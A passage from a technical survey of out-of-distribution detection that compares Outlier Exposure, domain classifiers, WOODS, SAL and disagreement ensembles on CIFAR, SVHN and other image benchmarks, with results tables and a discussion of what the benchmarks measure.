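where f_k(x) is the probability the model gives to class k, y is the correct class and K is the number of classes. The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30, while a model that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each has a loss of 4.15. The network therefore learns to be unsure about the auxiliary inputs, and the hope is that it will also be unsure about other unfamiliar ones.

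For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the auxiliary data was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from it. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, then tested the networks on several other collections and on artificial noise. The table gives average AUCs:

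| Source | Auxiliary data | Highest class probability | After Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Movie reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

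Outlier Exposure also helped a model that estimates the density of images. Trained on CIFAR-10, this model assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUC for detecting house numbers was only 0.158. Outlier Exposure raised the AUC to 0.758.

The auxiliary collection had to be varied and realistic. Adding noise to source images did not work because the network memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Images from a generative model raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and then training on real photographs raised it to 0.972. Variety mattered more than size. Increasing the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the auxiliary data from 10 to 30 clearly improved a CIFAR-10 detector, but going beyond 50 barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference.

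Hendrycks and colleagues also found that auxiliary data can be too easy to distinguish from the source data. Their text detectors improved when they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the source text, because the network could otherwise rely on superficial cues.

### What these methods estimate

Outlier Exposure doesn't explicitly train a domain classifier, but its score contains one, as Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They worked out what several methods would learn from unlimited data. Only the order of the scores matters for a detector, so two scores are equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

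Let s(x) be the probability that x came from the source rather than the auxiliary data, which is what a domain classifier estimates. Let m(x) be the highest class probability that a perfect task model would give x if x were a source input. The argument for Outlier Exposure, with balanced samples and λ = 1, is short:

1. Among training inputs that look like x, a share s(x) come from the source and have real labels. The rest have a target that is uniform over the K classes.
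2. The loss is smallest when the model's output equals the average of these targets.
3. For class k, that average is s(x) × P(k | x, source) + [1 − s(x)]/K.
4. The highest class probability is therefore s(x) × [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K.

The score is high only if x looks like a source input and clearly belongs to one class. If the auxiliary and later outliers have the same distribution, s(x) alone gives the best ranking, and including m(x) can make the ranking worse. For example, with two classes, an ordinary input that is equally likely to belong to either gets a score of ½, the same as an input that is certainly an outlier.

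A second method adds a "background" class for the auxiliary inputs. One minus the probability of this class is s(x), and the highest probability among the ordinary classes is s(x) × m(x). A third method uses the energy, −log Σ exp(z_k), where the z_k are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Training pushes the energy toward a low value a for source inputs and a high value b for auxiliary inputs. The best compromise between the two targets at x is s(x)a + [1 − s(x)]b, which falls steadily as s(x) rises, so ranking by energy is equivalent to ranking by s(x). Adding a constant to every raw output changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so the network can reach this energy without changing its classifications.

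The same reasoning applies to detectors that flag inputs with a low source density, because they are equivalent to a domain classifier trained against uniform noise, like the second classifier in the sensor example. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why density works poorly on images. A classifier trained to tell photographs of cats from random pixels learns little about photographs of other things.

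Real networks are trained on limited data, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally, using the same architecture and training schedule for most of them. The auxiliary data was OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The miss rate below is the share of novel inputs a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of source inputs, so random guessing would have a miss rate of 95%.

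| Detector | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model without auxiliary data | Highest class probability | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | s(m − 1/K) + 1/K | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Energy training | Equivalent to s | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Background class | s | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Background class | s × m | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| Separate domain classifier | s | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Domain classifier sharing a network with the task model | s | 19.6% | 31.9% |
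| The same shared network | s × m | 16.0% | 33.0% |

All the methods that use auxiliary data did much better than the plain task model, and the differences among them were small, as the theory suggests. Sharing a network improved the domain classifier, particularly on CIFAR-10. A shared network can also be trained on source inputs without task labels, because the domain classifier only requires labels for where each input came from. When only 10% of the source images had task labels, training it this way worked better than Outlier Exposure.

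### When the auxiliary data resembles none of the outliers

These averages include test sets that are easy to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the source, Outlier Exposure missed none of the two kinds of artificial noise and none of the photographs of classrooms. Novel classes from CIFAR-100 are much harder, and Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on them after training with three different auxiliary collections:

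| Auxiliary data | No auxiliary data | Outlier Exposure | Domain classifier (s) | Domain classifier and task model (s × m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.9% | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| OpenImages | 60.4% | 54.1% | 77.5% | 58.8% |
| SVHN | 62.9% | 60.6% | 77.0% | 60.8% |

The source and the novel images are the same in every row. Outlier Exposure reduced the miss rate by 37 percentage points with the first collection, 6 with the second and 2 with the third. Some details of training also differed between the rows, but a likely reason for the large gain is that CIFAR's creators drew its images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Even without the CIFAR images, that collection probably contains many pictures like them. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, so developers can't count on repeating that result.

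The domain classifier trained on house numbers separated new house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly. On five other collections of photographs it missed 81% on average, compared with 65% for a task model that had no auxiliary data. Outlier Exposure missed 63%, so nearly all of its gain had disappeared. (The baseline comes from a matching earlier experiment, because its figures appear under the wrong column headings in the results for this one.)

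With CIFAR-100 as the source and OpenImages as the auxiliary data, the domain classifier missed 95.3% of CIFAR-10's images, no better than guessing. The plain task model, which uses no auxiliary data, missed 80.6%, and Outlier Exposure missed 84.6%. When the situation is unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s × m, because the task model's confidence still provides some information when s does not. In these experiments, the miss rate of s × m was usually close to or below the rate without auxiliary data.

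### WOODS

The stream from a deployed model is more likely to contain the right kinds of outlier, but most of it may be ordinary. Outlier Exposure would then train the task model to be unsure about ordinary inputs as well. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, avoid this conflict with a method called WOODS. It looks for a detector and task model that

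- accept as few stream inputs as possible,
- flag at most a share α of source inputs, and
- keep the task model's loss on source inputs below a limit τ.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that, among detectors that stay within the false-alarm limit, the one that flags the most stream inputs also flags the largest number of novel inputs, so the developer doesn't need to know π.

Counting accepted inputs doesn't give a network a gradient to follow, so WOODS replaces each count with a smooth function of the energy. Training then proceeds as follows:

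1. Start from the trained task model.
2. Draw a small batch of source inputs and another from the stream. Adjust the network to accept fewer stream inputs, with a penalty for exceeding either limit.
3. After each pass through the data, update the weights of the two penalties. If a limit is still exceeded by more than a small tolerance, increase its penalty further.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of passes.

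Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 5% and τ to twice the task model's original loss. They also used some known outliers for validation, which a developer with only an unlabelled stream would not have.

### SAL

Du, Fang and colleagues proposed finding the likely outliers first. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call the method SAL, for "Separate And Learn". It filters the stream by gradients, which describe how the task model's weights would have to change to fit an input better:

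1. Train the task model on the labelled source sample and compute the average gradient over that sample.
2. For each stream input, compute the gradient using the model's own predicted label, and subtract the source average.
3. Find the single direction v along which these differences are largest, measured by the sum of their squared projections.
4. Score each stream input by its own squared projection onto v.
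5. Choose a threshold T that about 95% of source inputs fall below, and treat stream inputs above it as candidate outliers.
6. Train a binary classifier to separate the source sample from the candidates, while continuing to train the task model.

The last step is a standard domain classifier, except that the filter has already removed most of the ordinary inputs from the target side. On CIFAR-100, with photographs of textures as the novel inputs, the filter selected 3.7% of the ordinary inputs in the stream and 70% of the novel ones as candidates. If π was 0.1, as in the main experiments, about 68% of the candidates were novel, compared with 10% of the stream.

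Du and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of filtering error. Under their assumptions, the share of novel inputs that the filter misses is at most

max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M) + terms that shrink as the samples grow,

where M is the largest possible score. Δ increases with the discrepancy between the stream and the source, and decreases with the lowest loss any task model can reach on the source. If Δ is at least π, the first term is zero. If Δ is 0.08, π is 0.1 and T is small compared with M, the first term is about 20%. The limit on ordinary inputs wrongly selected also depends on the lowest source loss, so the guarantee is strongest when the original task is easy. A further theorem shows that when the filtering errors are small and the samples large, the final classifier is nearly as good as the best one of its type.

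The guarantee explains when the filter should work, but it doesn't give a usable error rate for a deep network. The remaining terms grow with the square root of d/n, where d is the number of parameters in the task model and n is the number of labelled inputs. With millions of parameters and 25,000 labelled images, d/n is far greater than 1.

### Results when the stream contains the right outliers

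Both groups used the same experiment. Half of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images served as the labelled source sample, and the other half supplied the ordinary part of the stream. The novel part came from one of five other image collections, with π = 0.1, and the test used new images from that same collection. The table gives miss rates at 5% false alarms:

| Detector | Uses the stream | House numbers | Textures | Scenes (Places365) | Average of all five | Task accuracy |
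|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | No | 84.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Energy | No | 85.8% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| ASH, which modifies the network's activations | No | 21.4% | 40.9% | 68.4% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 1.6% | 27.9% | 60.2% | 18.9% | 71.7% |
| WOODS | Yes | 0.5% | 17.9% | 37.9% | 11.5% | 74.8% |
| WOODS with a separate detection layer | Yes | 0.1% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% |
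| SAL | Yes | 0.1% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

The unlabelled stream helped every method that used it, including Outlier Exposure, which had to treat a stream of mostly ordinary images as outliers. Doing so also lowered its task accuracy by about four points. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the amount of labelled data, because the detectors that didn't use the stream had all 50,000 labelled images.

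SAL's advantage depended on its filter. When Du and colleagues replaced the filtering score with GradNorm, an earlier measure based on the size of the gradient, the average miss rate rose from 1.9% to 23.8%, which is worse than Outlier Exposure without any filter.

### When the later outliers differ

In that experiment, a detector trained on a stream with house numbers only had to find more house numbers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the outliers in the stream were 300,000 varied images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the test outliers still came from the five other collections. The averages over those five are:

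| π | Outlier Exposure | WOODS | WOODS on new images from the stream's own collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.4% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.6% | 54.3% | 55.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 47.9% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 46.6% | 45.6% |

Compared with the energy score without auxiliary data, WOODS at π = 0.1 lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points when the outliers matched and by 18, a little under a third as much, when they didn't.

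The last column suggests that the mismatch isn't the only reason. WOODS missed about as many new images from the collection it had trained on as from the five others. A few thousand house numbers are enough to learn from because they all look alike, but outliers of many different kinds are hard to learn even when the later ones come from the same distribution. The result also depends on a varied auxiliary set. A stream that has so far contained only one kind of outlier is closer to the experiment in which Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers and the gain almost vanished.

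WOODS outperformed Outlier Exposure most clearly when π, the fraction of outliers in the auxiliary data, was small. When the auxiliary set contained only outliers, the constraints in WOODS no longer helped. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect the version with a separate detection layer to do worse than the energy version on new kinds of outlier, even though it did better on familiar ones. Without auxiliary data, the new layer would do no better than chance, while the energy score already detects outliers to some extent.

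### Training on the batch to be judged

The third option avoids the problem of changing outliers by training a new detector whenever a new batch arrives. Țifrea and colleagues describe a hospital that runs a detector at the end of each week to look for new diseases in that week's X-rays. Their full method produces an ensemble of K networks by repeating the early-stopped training with a different arbitrary label for the batch each time.

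On an ordinary X-ray, all the networks should still give the correct diagnosis. On a novel one, each should give its own arbitrary label. The score is the average total variation distance between the class probabilities of two networks:

score(x) = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ ½ Σ_c |f_i,c(x) − f_j,c(x)|, with the outer sum over all pairs i < j,

where f_i,c(x) is the probability network i gives to class c. The score is 0 if all the networks agree exactly and 1 if each is certain of a different class. Like Detectron, the method trains classifiers to disagree on the target sample, but it uses the disagreement to judge single inputs.

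Țifrea and colleagues split the classes of three datasets in half, using one half as the source and the other as the novel classes. Half of each unlabelled batch was novel. The AUCs on new images were:

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Outlier Exposure | Domain classifier, stopped early | Kiryo and colleagues' method, given π | Disagreement ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
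| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Of the methods that used the unlabelled batch, only the disagreement ensemble beat an ordinary ensemble on all three datasets, by a modest 0.03 to 0.09. The domain classifier beat the ordinary ensemble on only one. The conditions also favoured learning from the batch, because half its inputs were novel and most real batches contain far fewer.

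### What the benchmarks measure

Detectors that score almost perfectly when the outliers come from another collection do much worse when the novel classes come from the same one. Novel classes from the same collection are more similar in content to the source data, but that may not fully explain the gap, because collections can also differ in how their images were resized or compressed. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a difference in resizing method would let a domain classifier separate its training data perfectly without learning anything that applies to other outliers. If the unlabelled stream and the test outliers come from the same collection, such a difference would raise the test score too, and we couldn't tell from a near-zero miss rate whether the detector relied on it.

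Benchmarks also differ in what they count as out-of-distribution. Du and colleagues use the term for inputs from classes the task model wasn't trained on, but these can overlap with the classes it was trained on. CIFAR-10, for example, has a class for trucks, and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. If a detector accepts a pickup truck and the task model then labels it "truck", both are arguably right, but the benchmark counts the image as a miss.

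Almansour and Tonguz use the term for any image from another collection, even if its class is familiar. In their 2026 comparison, six detectors without auxiliary data separated aerial photographs in one collection from those in another with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Because the task model's accuracy fell only from 98% to 84%, a detector that flagged exactly the model's mistakes would have an AUC of 0.57. A developer who wants to catch mistakes should therefore not choose a detector by this measure alone.

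Tests outside the standard image collections can still use unfamiliar inputs that differ from those a detector needs to catch in practice. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests detectors for a model that classifies plant diseases, and calls WOODS's assumptions the most realistic of any method it studies. Its simulated stream mixes plant images with pictures from ImageNet-O, a general collection of photographs of other things. Detecting those pictures would be useful if people upload the wrong photograph, but a farmer with a new crop disease needs the detector to flag an unfamiliar pattern on a leaf. That task is closer to the split-class experiments, where unlabelled data helped much less.
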